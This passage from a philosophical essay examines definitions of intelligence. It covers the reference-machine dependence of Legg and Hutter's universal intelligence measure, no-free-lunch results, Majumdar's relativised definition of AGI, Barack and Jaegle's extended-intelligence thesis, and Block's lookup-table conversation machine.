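Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents ranked. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and they thought the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to any natural choice of machine. Eight years later, Hutter and the AI researcher Jan Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted. Their version of the measure discounts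 future rewards and covers a slightly wider class of environments, but the idea is the same.

One of their constructions is an environment where only the first action matters. An agent that starts with action α gets the maximum reward forever, which they call heaven, and an agent that starts with β gets nothing forever, which they call hell. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight and all the others share the remaining 0.1%, every agent that starts with α scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with β scores below 0.001. The agents can't know which action is which, so the score mostly measures whether their first move was lucky.

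The same trick works against AIXI. Someone who knows which action AIXI takes first can give nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. AIXI, which has the highest possible score under the old weights, then scores as close to zero as we like, and every agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1.

Leike and Hutter can also give almost any agent a nearly maximal score. For an agent that does nothing, they use an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives it no further reward once it does anything else. If this environment has enough weight, and doing nothing earns at least some reward, the best policy is to do nothing, so the idle agent scores close to the maximum. The construction works for any agent that a computer could run. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

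### Why "only a constant" is not enough

The usual reply is that the choice of reference machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant. Any reference machine can imitate any other if given a translator, a program that lets it run the other machine's programs. If the translator is 200 bits long, switching machines can't raise any environment's complexity by more than 200 bits. For a string with a complexity of a billion bits, that difference is negligible.

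But the formula gives most weight to the environments with the shortest programs, and 200 bits is a large difference for them. Adding ten bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by about a thousand. In the example with A and B, no complexity changed by more than two bits, and the order still reversed. If a new machine changed every weight by the same factor, the factor would cancel out and the ranking would stay the same. But the constant only limits how much each weight can change, so within that limit one environment's weight can rise while another's falls.

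If the translators are ten bits long in each direction, each weight can rise or fall by a factor of up to 1,024, so A is sure to stay ahead of B only if A's score is more than a million times B's. No agent can have such a lead over a reasonable opponent. Leike and Hutter mention that an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 under a suitably symmetric choice of weights. Since no agent can reach 1, even AIXI scores less than twice as much as the random agent.

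The reply about constants works much better for prediction than for action. A program that predicts a sequence sees each new symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so experience eventually corrects poor initial beliefs, and a different reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that opening a certain door leads to hell, it will leave the door shut and never find out it was wrong. This is why AIXI, built with one reference machine's weights, can score close to the minimum under another's.

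Requiring short translators would not rule out all rigged machines. The machine that favours a chosen agent can run programs written for the ordinary machine with about ten extra bits, if the agent is to come within a thousandth of the top score. A translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured agent, but that description is short if the agent does nothing. Even if we required short translators both ways, we would still have to choose a standard machine to compare the others with. Leike and Hutter call their own rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by considering how easily machines imitate one another. He looked for a stable set of probabilities over the machines and found that none exists.

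These results show that nothing in the formula prevents two ordinary programming languages from giving opposite answers about whether a chess program is more intelligent than a dog, but they don't show that this would happen. Legg and Hutter expected simple machines to give roughly the same answers, which may be right, but they offered no proof. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that general results of this sort are unlikely, because any interesting theorem about the measure would have to hinge on the specific choices in its definition. It also objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex.

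### No free lunch

If we tried to avoid choosing weights by counting all possible problems equally, every learning method would do equally well, on average, on cases it hasn't seen. This result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert made famous.

Suppose five parcels each belong in either the left or the right bin. The robot learns that the first four go left and has to guess the fifth. Of the 32 possible assignments, two fit what it has seen, one with the fifth parcel on the left and one with it on the right. If both count equally, the robot has a 50% chance of being right, whether it expects another left or concludes from four lefts that the next parcel must go right. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result for any number of possible labels, which here are the bins. With two bins, every method gets half of the unseen cases wrong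 on average, and with ten bins it gets nine-tenths of them wrong.

Some critics concluded that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it gives simpler environments more weight instead of counting them all equally. "Always left" is a simpler rule than "left four times, then right", so it gets more weight, and the robot that expects another left does better. They acknowledged that someone might prove a similar theorem about computable agents under their own weights, but they knew of none.

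The reply is sound, and equal weighting is a stranger assumption than it looks, because it treats the world as almost certainly noise, where past experience is worthless. Most possible assignments of parcels to bins have no pattern at all. With a thousand parcels, at most one assignment in 1,024 has a description even eleven bits shorter than the plain list of a thousand lefts and rights. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well a learner's preferences match the problems it meets. A preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple.

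The theorem shows that every learner gets the same score if we count all problems equally. This doesn't mean that general ability is impossible, but any measure that distinguishes good learners from bad ones has to count some problems more than others.

### A definition with the choices written in

A recent proposal makes these choices part of the definition. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, holds that the sentence "This system is an AGI" is incomplete until we specify four things:

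- the family of tasks
- the task distribution, which is the weight on each task in the family
- the method of scoring
- the resources the agent may use, including computing power, memory, time, practice and outside tools

An agent then has to meet nine conditions. For breadth, it must reach a set score on all but a small share of the tasks. For adaptivity, it must reach that score after limited practice on a task. For transfer, experience with earlier tasks must improve its average on new ones by a set margin. If it can do two tasks separately, it must usually be able to combine them with moderately more resources. Small permitted changes to a task must rarely lower its score by much. Finally, it must pursue goals that people give it in general terms, gain from using tools, know how likely it is to succeed, and keep within any constraints.

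Some of these conditions oddly exclude very capable agents. Scores cannot exceed 1, and tools must raise the agent's average by a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.05, an agent that already averages 0.98 without tools cannot meet the condition, so it doesn't count as an AGI. The transfer condition also excludes an agent that does nearly as well as possible from the start. But the four-part specification doesn't depend on these details. It fits the task-based definition well, and it lets two people write down and compare what they mean by a "wide range of environments".

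Majumdar claims to prove several limits on any such definition. The first is that an agent can be an AGI under one task distribution but not under another. His proof takes a task the agent does well and a task it does badly, and considers one distribution containing only the first task and another containing only the second. If we set the pass marks between the two scores, he argues, the agent meets the conditions under the first distribution but not under the second.

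The failure is easy to establish, since the agent only has to miss one condition. The other distribution contains only one task, which makes it an odd test of generality. To be an AGI under it, the agent still has to meet all nine conditions, and a high score on the task doesn't guarantee that. The agent could score highly without gaining from tools, benefiting from practice on earlier tasks, or having accurate confidence.

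We can reach the same conclusion from a different starting point. Suppose an agent meets all nine conditions under a broad distribution but fails at least one task in the family. We can move weight onto that task until the agent fails too often to be an AGI by this definition. This argument needs only the breadth condition and the assumption that such an agent exists.

### How small a shift breaks the definition

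Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small perturbations of the task distribution" can take away an agent's status as an AGI. If this were true, the status would be useless in practice, because the tasks people bring to a system change a little every day.

His theorem doesn't support the claim, because it covers only shifts larger than the share of failures that the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of tasks, and a particular agent fails 2%. If we replace 1% of the tasks with one that it always fails, its failure rate rises to 2.98%, and it still meets the definition. Its failure rate doesn't exceed 5% until we have replaced about 3.1% of the tasks.

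However the tasks are chosen, an arbitrarily small shift can disqualify an agent only if the agent is already at the limit. Majumdar measures a shift by the largest change it makes to the total weight of any set of tasks. The tasks that the agent fails are one such set, so a shift of less than three percentage points cannot raise its failure rate by three points.

The example also suggests that a better system can be measurably more robust to shifts in the task distribution. If it cuts its failures from 4% to 1%, the shift it can withstand grows from one percentage point to four. A buyer would want to know this, which makes it a more useful conclusion than Majumdar's. He says that making systems larger does not remove their sensitivity to the task distribution, which is true as long as they fail some task.

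Majumdar's theorem on robustness goes wrong at a similar point. The robustness condition allows a share of exceptions, but he argues that an agent fails it if some change to the tasks lowers its score by more than the permitted amount on even a small share of them. If the condition allows exceptions on 5% of tasks and the change lowers the score too far on only 2%, the agent still passes. The theorem holds only when the definition allows no exceptions.

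Majumdar also argues that no program can reliably decide whether an agent is an AGI, and that a machine therefore cannot certify itself or its successors. He relies on Rice's theorem, which is that no program can always correctly answer a non-trivial question about what other programs compute. This is because some programs run forever. But Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory, so if the list of tasks is finite, a tester can run the agent on each one and stop it when its time is up. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, though a long list could require far too much computation.

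Majumdar calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive a category error if they don't specify the tasks and how to score them. This is a fair criticism of a forecaster who says only that AGI will arrive in 2030, but it doesn't apply to one who names a list of tasks, a pass mark and a budget. Forecasters can follow Majumdar's own definition to do this.

### Orders that no weighting can reverse

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If we add a third agent, C, to the earlier example, and it scores 0.9 in the coin game and 0.8 in both the maze and the card game, then it does at least as well as A and B in every environment. C scores 0.75 on machine X and 0.7125 on machine Y, ahead of both agents each time. With any other weights, as long as none is negative, C still scores at least as high as both. Its lead over A is the sum of the differences between their scores, each multiplied by a weight,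 and none of those differences is negative. C and A tie if all the weight is on the coin game.

One of Majumdar's theorems has a similar use. He proves that an agent's lowest average across all possible distributions over a finite list of tasks equals its score on its worst task. He concludes that no definition of AGI can rest on passing a fixed average under every distribution. But C's worst score is 0.8, so its average is at least 0.8 under every distribution over these three tasks. Scoring at least 0.8 on every listed task is a clear requirement that doesn't involve weights. It is very demanding when the list is long, because an agent fails if it scores below 0.8 on even one task.

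Over all computable environments, no agent has a lead like C's. Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent and any rival that behaves differently, we can construct an environment where the agent does better. The environment plays out a history after which the two would act differently, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent's action is chosen and no reward otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it cannot do at least as well in every environment. Some environments even reward an agent for doing nothing. Legg and Hutter included every environment so that the score would not depend on anyone's selection, but as a result, every comparison between two agents that behave differently depends on how the environments are weighted.

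With a shorter list of tasks, one agent will sometimes do best on all of them, but often each agent does best on some, and their ranking then depends on how much each task counts. The ranking is therefore relative to the distribution of tasks. Leike and Hutter call it subjective, but that is a different property. Suppose a rival to the parcel-sorting robot puts 75% of parcels in the right bin in both warehouses, while the original robot still gets 95% right in the bright warehouse and 40% in the dim one. If 70% of a company's parcels go through the bright warehouse, the original robot gets 78.5% right overall and is the better choice. If only 20% do, it gets 51% right, and the rival is better.

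Two managers who disagreed about which robot was better could settle the matter by counting parcels. Even without counting, they could agree that the original robot is better whenever more than about 64% of the parcels go through the bright warehouse. The company has a reason to use its own distribution of parcels, because those are the parcels it has to sort. We have no such count for the set of all computable environments. A reference machine assigns a weight to each environment, but it doesn't give us a reason to use those weights.

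## The view that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context

Legg and Hutter tried to make intelligence independent of context by averaging over every environment, but the result still depended on how the environments were weighted. David Barack of the University of Pennsylvania and Andrew Jaegle of the AI company DeepMind take the opposite approach in *Extended Intelligence* (2022). In their view, intelligence is a property of an agent-in-context, a system that consists of the agent and parts of its context, so an agent by itself is neither intelligent nor unintelligent. The question "How intelligent is the parcel-sorting robot?" has no answer on this view, but we can ask how intelligent the robot-in-the-bright-warehouse is.

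Barack and Jaegle accept that intelligence is about performing tasks, but they reject three assumptions they find in most AI research and psychology: that intelligence belongs to individuals, that it is general, and that a single scale can measure every agent. They describe their thesis as metaphysical, meaning it concerns which things in the world are intelligent, not what the word means or how to run a test.

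### An ant, a robot and a notebook

The idea that an agent's surroundings contribute to what it accomplishes is much older. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, illustrated it in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996, first published in 1969) with an ant that traces a complicated path around ridges and pebbles on a beach. He imagined a machine with roughly the ant's size and senses and a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it can't get over, and expected it to behave much like the ant. He suggested that the ant is quite simple and that most of the complexity in its path comes from the beach.

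Simon attributed less intelligence to the ant without attributing any to the beach. *Models of Environment* (2016) notes that Simon preferred symbolic models of thought to theories centred on the agent's situation, although in 1956 he compared his account of decision-making to Grey Walter's simple robots. He was also willing to draw the agent's boundary inside the head, since one of his chapter titles describes memory as an environment. Two people can therefore agree about how much an agent relies on its surroundings and still disagree about which part of the whole is the agent.

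In the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at MIT built robots that had no central map or plan. One of them, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its arm moved until a can stood between its fingers, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, without any signal from the arm. Brooks advised using the world as its own model, because a robot that can look again doesn't need to remember where the can was.

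Clark and Chalmers (1998) went further in *The Extended Mind* and argued that things outside the skull can be part of a mind. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease always carries a notebook. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so it contains some of his beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim from a less contentious part of their argument, that a calculator someone always carries and uses may be part of how she thinks.

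Clark and Chalmers include the notebook because it functions as a memory. Barack and Jaegle adapt the example but also include the streets of Manhattan, which don't, so they need a different argument.

### Dispositions and conditionals

Their argument starts from dispositions. A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass breaks when something strikes it. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a vase, which remains fragile even when nobody is close enough to hit it or when it is inside bubble wrap.

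Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks. A student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen, so her talent can't consist only of the problems she has solved. They prefer "disposition" to "mechanism" because people with very different brains can be equally intelligent. They are also wary of "capacity", because we might deny that someone whose pancakes are barely edible has the capacity to make them. Intelligence covers bad performance as well as good, as long as it meets a minimum that excludes things like rocks.

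The next premise is that every disposition makes some conditional sentence true. A fragile glass, for example, would break if something struck it. The philosopher C. B. Martin found counterexamples. Suppose a device makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but no current would flow if one did. Philosophers call such a device a fink. Similarly, a fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break if someone struck it.

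Barack and Jaegle reply that we should judge the conditional by what wires are actually like, and actual wires don't have finks. Likewise, they say, if someone asks what would fall from the sky if it rained water, we should assume that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, not some other liquid that people in an imaginary world call "water".

The reply works better for exotic devices than for packing, since people routinely pack fragile and valuable things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) remarks. But Barack and Jaegle need only the weak premise that there is always some condition under which a thing with a disposition would respond. They don't claim that the disposition always comes with one particular conditional. The packed glass satisfies the weak premise because it would break if someone unpacked it and then struck it.

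### A test for finding the right system

To show how a disposition can belong to a whole system, Barack and Jaegle consider a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. When properly connected, they will light any bulb screwed into the socket. The battery produces the current, the wire carries it, and the socket passes it to the bulb. No single part or pair of parts would light a bulb, so Barack and Jaegle conclude that the disposition belongs to all three together.

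Barack and Jaegle turn this reasoning into a test. An "autofink" would be a thing that has a disposition but always prevents itself from showing it. They argue that this is impossible. If part of a system always stops the system from responding, then it is false that the system would respond under the relevant condition, so the system doesn't have the disposition. The battery alone never lights a bulb, so if it were disposed to light bulbs, it would be an autofink. Either the battery lacks the disposition or we should attribute the disposition to a different system.

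Barack and Jaegle then apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto, whom they name after the man in Clark and Chalmers's example, has no notebook. He wants to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum but can't remember the way, so he turns at random and tries to avoid traffic and the East River. Because the streets form a regular grid, he gets there eventually. Notto has a notebook with directions and reaches his destination much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone while hiking and wants to get back to his car. He can't use the sun or bent twigs to find his way, and the woods have no grid to limit where he can go, so he wanders and never finds the car.

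Otto and Wotto have the same disease, and neither has a notebook or a phone. Barack and Jaegle attribute the difference between them to Manhattan. They attribute the difference between Otto and Notto to the notebook, since Notto would do no better than Otto without it. They generalize that any agent fails at its tasks without the right surroundings. If the agent alone had the disposition to perform its tasks, that disposition would be an autofink, which is impossible. They conclude that the disposition must belong to the agent together with its surroundings, such as Otto-in-Manhattan.

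### Sugar on a dry table

A lump of sugar is soluble even if there is no water in the house, because "soluble" means roughly that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Water is part of that condition, but it doesn't have to be part of the thing that is soluble.

We can treat Manhattan in the same way. Wherever Otto is, even asleep in Ohio, it is true that he would get to the museum if someone set him down in Manhattan and he wanted to go. Barack and Jaegle themselves put Manhattan in the condition when they first apply the test. They ask what would happen if Otto were there, and they find that he passes. Later they say that "Otto without Manhattan" fails the test. But when Otto is somewhere else, the condition isn't met, so his failure to reach the museum is no more evidence against his disposition than the dry sugar's failure to dissolve is against its solubility. Wotto has the disposition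 too, since he would reach the museum about as slowly as Otto if someone drove him to Manhattan.

The same choice arises with the bulb. Lighting a bulb requires a bulb as much as it requires a battery, but Barack and Jaegle leave the bulb out of the system and put it in the condition, so that the system lights a bulb *if someone screws one in*. We could put the wire and the socket in the condition too. Then the battery alone is disposed to light a bulb if someone connects the two properly. We can't use the autofink test to choose between these descriptions, because it works only after we have decided what belongs in the condition.

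It is also odd to say that Wotto prevents himself from navigating. Barack and Jaegle describe someone who is disposed to stay awake after drinking coffee but passes out because the air contains too little oxygen. They count the lack of oxygen as a fink, and it is a fact about the air, not the coffee drinker. A lack of streets is likewise a fact about the woods, so Wotto is not his own fink.

Philosophers also disagree about whether autofinks are possible. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the same internal structure as a fragile glass, but containing something that would change that structure if the object were struck. He thinks the object is not fragile. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that if we accept finks, we should accept finks inside the object too. Her view is plausible for people. A pianist who freezes whenever anyone listens may play beautifully when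 she believes she is alone, and we wouldn't say she can't play. But even if Choi is right, the objection about sugar remains.

### General and specific ability

Philosophers of ability distinguish between specific and general abilities, and the distinction applies to cases like Otto's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. A second player has the same training but no racquet, and she is miles from the nearest court. She can't serve now, so she lacks the specific ability, but she can clearly serve in some sense, and this is the general ability.

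Otto and Wotto both have a general ability to find their way, slowly, through cities with a regular grid, but only Otto is in a position to use it. Wotto lacks the specific ability to get to his car and the general ability to find his way through woods. A forester locked in a cellar has that general ability but can't use it.

A general ability in this sense need not be broad. The encyclopedia reports Simon Kittle's distinction between "global" abilities, which an agent can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, and "local" ones, which it can exercise only in a narrow range. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court with very little wind has a general ability to serve, even while she sits at home, but it is a local one. Otto's ability to navigate is also local. Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" describes something closer to a global ability, which an agent can have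 without being in any of those environments at the time.

Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one account, having a specific ability means having a general ability and the opportunity to use it. On another, having a general ability means having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances. The second account gives context a large role, because we can't define a general ability without mentioning circumstances. But even on this account, the ability to serve in tennis belongs to the player, not to the player and the court together.

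Kadri Vihvelin's separate distinction between narrow and wide abilities applies to the notebook. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on what it is like inside, while its wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. If Otto and Notto have the same memories and the same brain damage, they have the same narrow abilities, but Notto has a wider ability to get to places because he has directions in his pocket. We can describe all three men in these terms without treating the streets or the notebook as part of anyone.

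### Oxygen, language and tennis opponents

Barack and Jaegle raise a version of the sugar objection themselves. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Why, then, should Manhattan be part of what navigates? They call this problem "profound" and admit that the autofink test can't solve it, because the test can't distinguish the parts of a system from the things outside it that it needs.

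To solve this, Barack and Jaegle add a second condition, which they call the specificity condition. Something outside the agent counts as part of the intelligent system only if it is not present across different types of task. Otto can't navigate without oxygen, but he also can't play tennis or do sums without it, so oxygen is an outside requirement and not part of the system. A street grid helps him navigate but doesn't help with sums, so it is part of the system. The condition might seem to exclude the agent, which is also present across types of task, but they reply that asking which surroundings to include already assumes an agent.

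The new condition does not work for the kind of case it was meant to solve. Water is necessary for dissolving sugar but not for burning or crushing it, so the condition would make water part of what is soluble. Barack and Jaegle offer the condition only for agents and tasks, but it gives strange results there too. Ana needs an opponent to play a tennis match, but not to do sums or find the museum. If her opponent is Maria, Maria meets the condition and becomes part of the system that is good at tennis. When Ana wins, the system that succeeds therefore includes the player who lost.

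Language is a harder case for them because they count it as context, listing it with technology among the cultural artifacts that surround people. But people use language to sit exams, follow recipes, negotiate, plan journeys and learn tennis. If "present across types of task" means present in a great many types, the condition excludes language along with oxygen. If it means every type, language still counts as context, since people can catch a ball without it, but the condition then excludes very little.

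Neither reading suits a language model. It uses both language and electricity in nearly everything it does, so the condition excludes both. Yet few things outside a language model matter more to its success than the language people have written and the people who read its answers. Barack and Jaegle could divide language into smaller pieces and say, for example, that the vocabulary of contract law is specific to legal work, which would keep some language in the system. But a lawyer who has learned this vocabulary takes it with her wherever she goes, so much of it is already part of the agent.

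The specificity condition also reverses the reasoning behind the extended mind. In Clark and Chalmers's example, it matters that the man always has his notebook with him and relies on it as others rely on memory. The more he uses it, the stronger the case for treating it as part of his mind. Under the specificity condition, the notebook is part of the system if he uses it only for directions. If he starts to use it for recipes, birthdays and tennis scores as well, it becomes more like oxygen and no longer counts as part of the system.

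Barack and Jaegle say that their two conditions handle a range of central cases and that others will be troublesome. They don't claim that the conditions are always necessary or sufficient. That is reasonable for borderline cases, but language is central to what people can do, and the thesis is much less interesting if we can't use it to decide whether language is part of the intelligent system.

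### Fred and George

Barack and Jaegle draw three conclusions from their thesis. Intelligence is context-bound, because we can't separate it from the context in which an agent acts. It is task-particular, because a change of context can change the task. For instance, a mathematics exam with a calculator tests different skills from the same exam without one. Finally, it is incommensurable, meaning that any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context, so no single scale can rank all agents.

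They illustrate the first conclusion with two toolmakers. Fred belongs to the Mousterian culture, a stone-tool tradition known mostly from Neanderthal sites. After years of apprenticeship and frustrating experiments, he makes the sharpest and most reliable hand axes of his time. George lives in the year 3000 in a city in the clouds, where robots look after him and language models answer his questions. His job is to press buttons in the right order so that machines produce tool parts. If he stops paying attention, the machines make the parts a little less efficiently.

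Fred seems more intelligent, but George's parts are far better than Fred's axes and take him much less effort. George would also beat Fred in a modern aptitude test, because he went to school and spent six months half-heartedly preparing for the exam. But George would do badly in a test of the skills that Fred's life required. Barack and Jaegle warn that Fred might not do better than George even if both had grown up in George's world. Fred's success depended partly on his family's status and on his willingness to obey a master for years, and obedience may be less useful in the year 3000.

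The example shows that output is a poor measure of the person who produces it, but it doesn't rule out separating George from his machines. Suppose they make 900 parts an hour when he is asleep and 1,000 when he is paying attention. His contribution is then 100 parts an hour. If Fred took over the controls after a month's training and the machines made 1,050, we would have some evidence that Fred was better at the job than George. This comparison changes the agent and keeps the context the same, so we learn something about the two men, though only about how they perform in this factory.

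Barack and Jaegle rely on comparisons like this themselves. They note that one agent performs differently in different contexts, and that different agents perform differently in the same context. These facts give us equally good reasons to mention the context and the agent when we explain success.

### Incommensurable intelligences and AGI

Barack and Jaegle support the claim about scales with a simple example in which one agent scores 1 on one test and 0 on another, while a second agent scores 0.5 on both. The agents tie if the tests are weighted equally, but nothing requires that. They also borrow two characters from Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin: a Resilient Expert, who does reasonably well in many conditions, and a Fragile Genius, who does brilliantly in a few. Barack and Jaegle think we can't say which is more intelligent without adding a rule for combining the results.

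This is the real problem of weights again. But Barack and Jaegle still allow a good deal of comparison, although the word "incommensurable" suggests that none is possible. They say that Otto is more intelligent with a notebook than without one, relative to a measure such as how often he arrives. Their conclusion is best read as requiring anyone who compares two agents to name the tasks, the measure and the conditions.

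If a researcher averages an AI agent's scores on a benchmark of a hundred tasks, Barack and Jaegle regard the whole set as one particular task, which is to get a high average. The result doesn't measure general intelligence, but it can still be useful if the tasks and test conditions resemble the ones that people care about. Likewise, they see IQ tests as measuring performance on a specific task in a specific context.

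Barack and Jaegle claim that artificial general intelligence, in the strict sense, is impossible. They argue that even a machine that beat the smartest human at every task people now do would not be a counterexample. Such a machine would need technology and infrastructure that don't exist yet. Once they existed, people would live in a new context that included the machine, much as George's context includes his machines. It would then be unfair to compare the machine with people today, who don't have it.

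People who own such a machine could certainly do more than people without one, but we can also ask what they would add to it. If a lawyer with the machine drafts no better contracts than the machine drafts alone, her employer has learned something important, even though the machine is part of her context. Barack and Jaegle's view doesn't rule out this result, since they allow us to compare performance on a fixed set of reference tasks, and a machine could do better than every person on every task in the set.

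They later soften the claim, saying that "truly general" AGI makes no sense unless someone qualifies what "general" means. Majumdar's four-part specification is one way to do that. With this qualification, the argument rules out only a machine that is general without reference to any tasks or conditions, which few people who forecast AGI have in mind. It doesn't set any limit on what a machine could do.

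### Which changes of context matter

If intelligence belongs to the agent together with its context, a new context would seem to produce a new intelligence. Notto with his notebook in the morning would be a different system from Notto with his notebook in the evening, and we couldn't compare the two. The word "intelligent" would then be useless, because each use would apply to only one occasion.

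Barack and Jaegle answer with an analogy to fitting a line to data. In the equation y = mx + b, the slope m and the intercept b are parameters, which determine the line. The variables x and y take different values along that line. Barack and Jaegle think circumstances divide in a similar way. Changing a parameter produces a new agent-in-context, while changing a variable puts the same one in a different state. For Notto, the time of day might be a variable and the notebook a parameter.

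They don't say which circumstances belong in which group, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose the parcel-sorting robot handles equal numbers of parcels in the bright warehouse and the dim one. If lighting is a parameter, there are two systems, one that gets 95% right and one that gets 40%. If lighting is a variable, there is one system that gets 67.5% right. A manager deciding whether to buy lamps needs the two separate figures, but the average is enough to estimate how many parcels will be missorted this year.

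The analogy shows that we can accept the thesis without counting every change as a new intelligence. But Barack and Jaegle say their view is compatible with making every circumstance a parameter, which brings back the original worry. Their view is also compatible with making most circumstances variables. An agent-in-context would then keep its identity across many different surroundings and be hard to distinguish from an ordinary agent with a general ability.

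### Three claims about context

The thesis is easier to judge if we separate three claims that its examples support to different degrees:

- An agent's success depends on its context.
- Whether it is true to call an agent intelligent depends on which context we have in mind.
- The context is part of what is intelligent.

Hardly anyone denies the first claim. Legg and Hutter's formula already includes it, since the expected reward depends on both the agent and the environment. Fred, George and the three walkers illustrate it well. Barack and Jaegle rightly stress that people can therefore improve an AI system by changing its context as well as its algorithms or hardware. A few lamps might help the robot more than new software would, and engineers can often improve a model's results by changing its harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools.

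The second claim is partly true. We can't say whether an agent has a specific ability without knowing where it is and what it has available. To say whether it has a general ability, we need to specify a range of conditions, but we don't need to know where the agent is now. Barack and Jaegle say that "A is intelligent" is short for "A-in-X is intelligent", where X is a context to which A has adapted. This fits many everyday remarks, but the sentence could equally be short for "A would do well in contexts like X", which is a statement about A. Majumdar accepts something like the second claim about AGI, but he still attributes the property to the system.

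The third claim doesn't follow from the second. The meaning of "poisonous", for example, depends on which animal we have in mind. Dark chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people. We have to mention the dog to say truthfully that such an amount is poisonous, but that doesn't make the dog part of the chocolate.

Some dispositions seem to depend on an object's surroundings. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that his key could lose its disposition to open his front door if someone changed the lock, even if the key stayed the same. Jennifer McKitrick gives weight, visibility and vulnerability as further examples. Seungbae Park disputes her definition and her examples, and other philosophers hold that an object's dispositions depend only on what it is like inside, given the laws of nature. If McKitrick is right, a town becomes vulnerable to flooding when the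 dyke beside it collapses, even if nothing in the town has changed. But the vulnerability still belongs to the town, not to the town together with the missing dyke. Intelligence could likewise depend on context and still belong to the agent.

David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes how dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response jointly. A key is disposed to open a certain kind of lock, and the lock is disposed to open for that kind of key. This pattern fits the examples better. Otto is disposed to find his way in a grid, and a grid is disposed to bring persistent walkers to where they want to go. This accounts for Manhattan's contribution to Otto's success and explains why he fails in the woods, without adding a third thing that is intelligent.

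The third claim might still be right about some systems, because the boundary of an agent is not always obvious. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticize Legg and Hutter's definition for assuming that a clear line already separates the agent from its environment. For Barack and Jaegle, an agent is at minimum a rule for choosing actions and the apparatus that carries it out, but they say they wouldn't mind if someone used "agent" for what they call an agent-in-context. This broader use is natural in some cases. When a law firm buys a contract checker that combines a language model with software for searching the firm's files, it makes sense to test the whole package as one agent.

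An agent with a wider boundary still depends on its context. The contract checker will do worse if the firm's files are out of date or a client writes in a language it handles badly. Even a single system made up of Notto, his notebook and the streets of Manhattan will fail to reach the museum if the address in the notebook is wrong or a parade has closed the road.

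## Definitions by learning or inner process

Barack and Jaegle looked for part of an agent's intelligence in its surroundings. Other critics of the task-based definition look at how the agent succeeds. A student who speaks French and a student who has memorised a stolen answer sheet may get the same mark in a French exam, but only the first knows French. These critics think that intelligence, like knowing French, requires more than success, although they disagree about what else an agent needs.

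### A table of every conversation

The best-known example is a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Programmers list every typed conversation that could fit in an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

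The machine replies sensibly to whatever the person types, so it is intelligent if intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine with a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

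Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The processing doesn't have to resemble ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he would call them intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. He calls the machine unintelligent because it only looks up its replies, not simply because programmers wrote them, and he would say the same if it had come into being by a cosmic accident.

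### Limits on memory and time

As far as we know, nobody could build this machine. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

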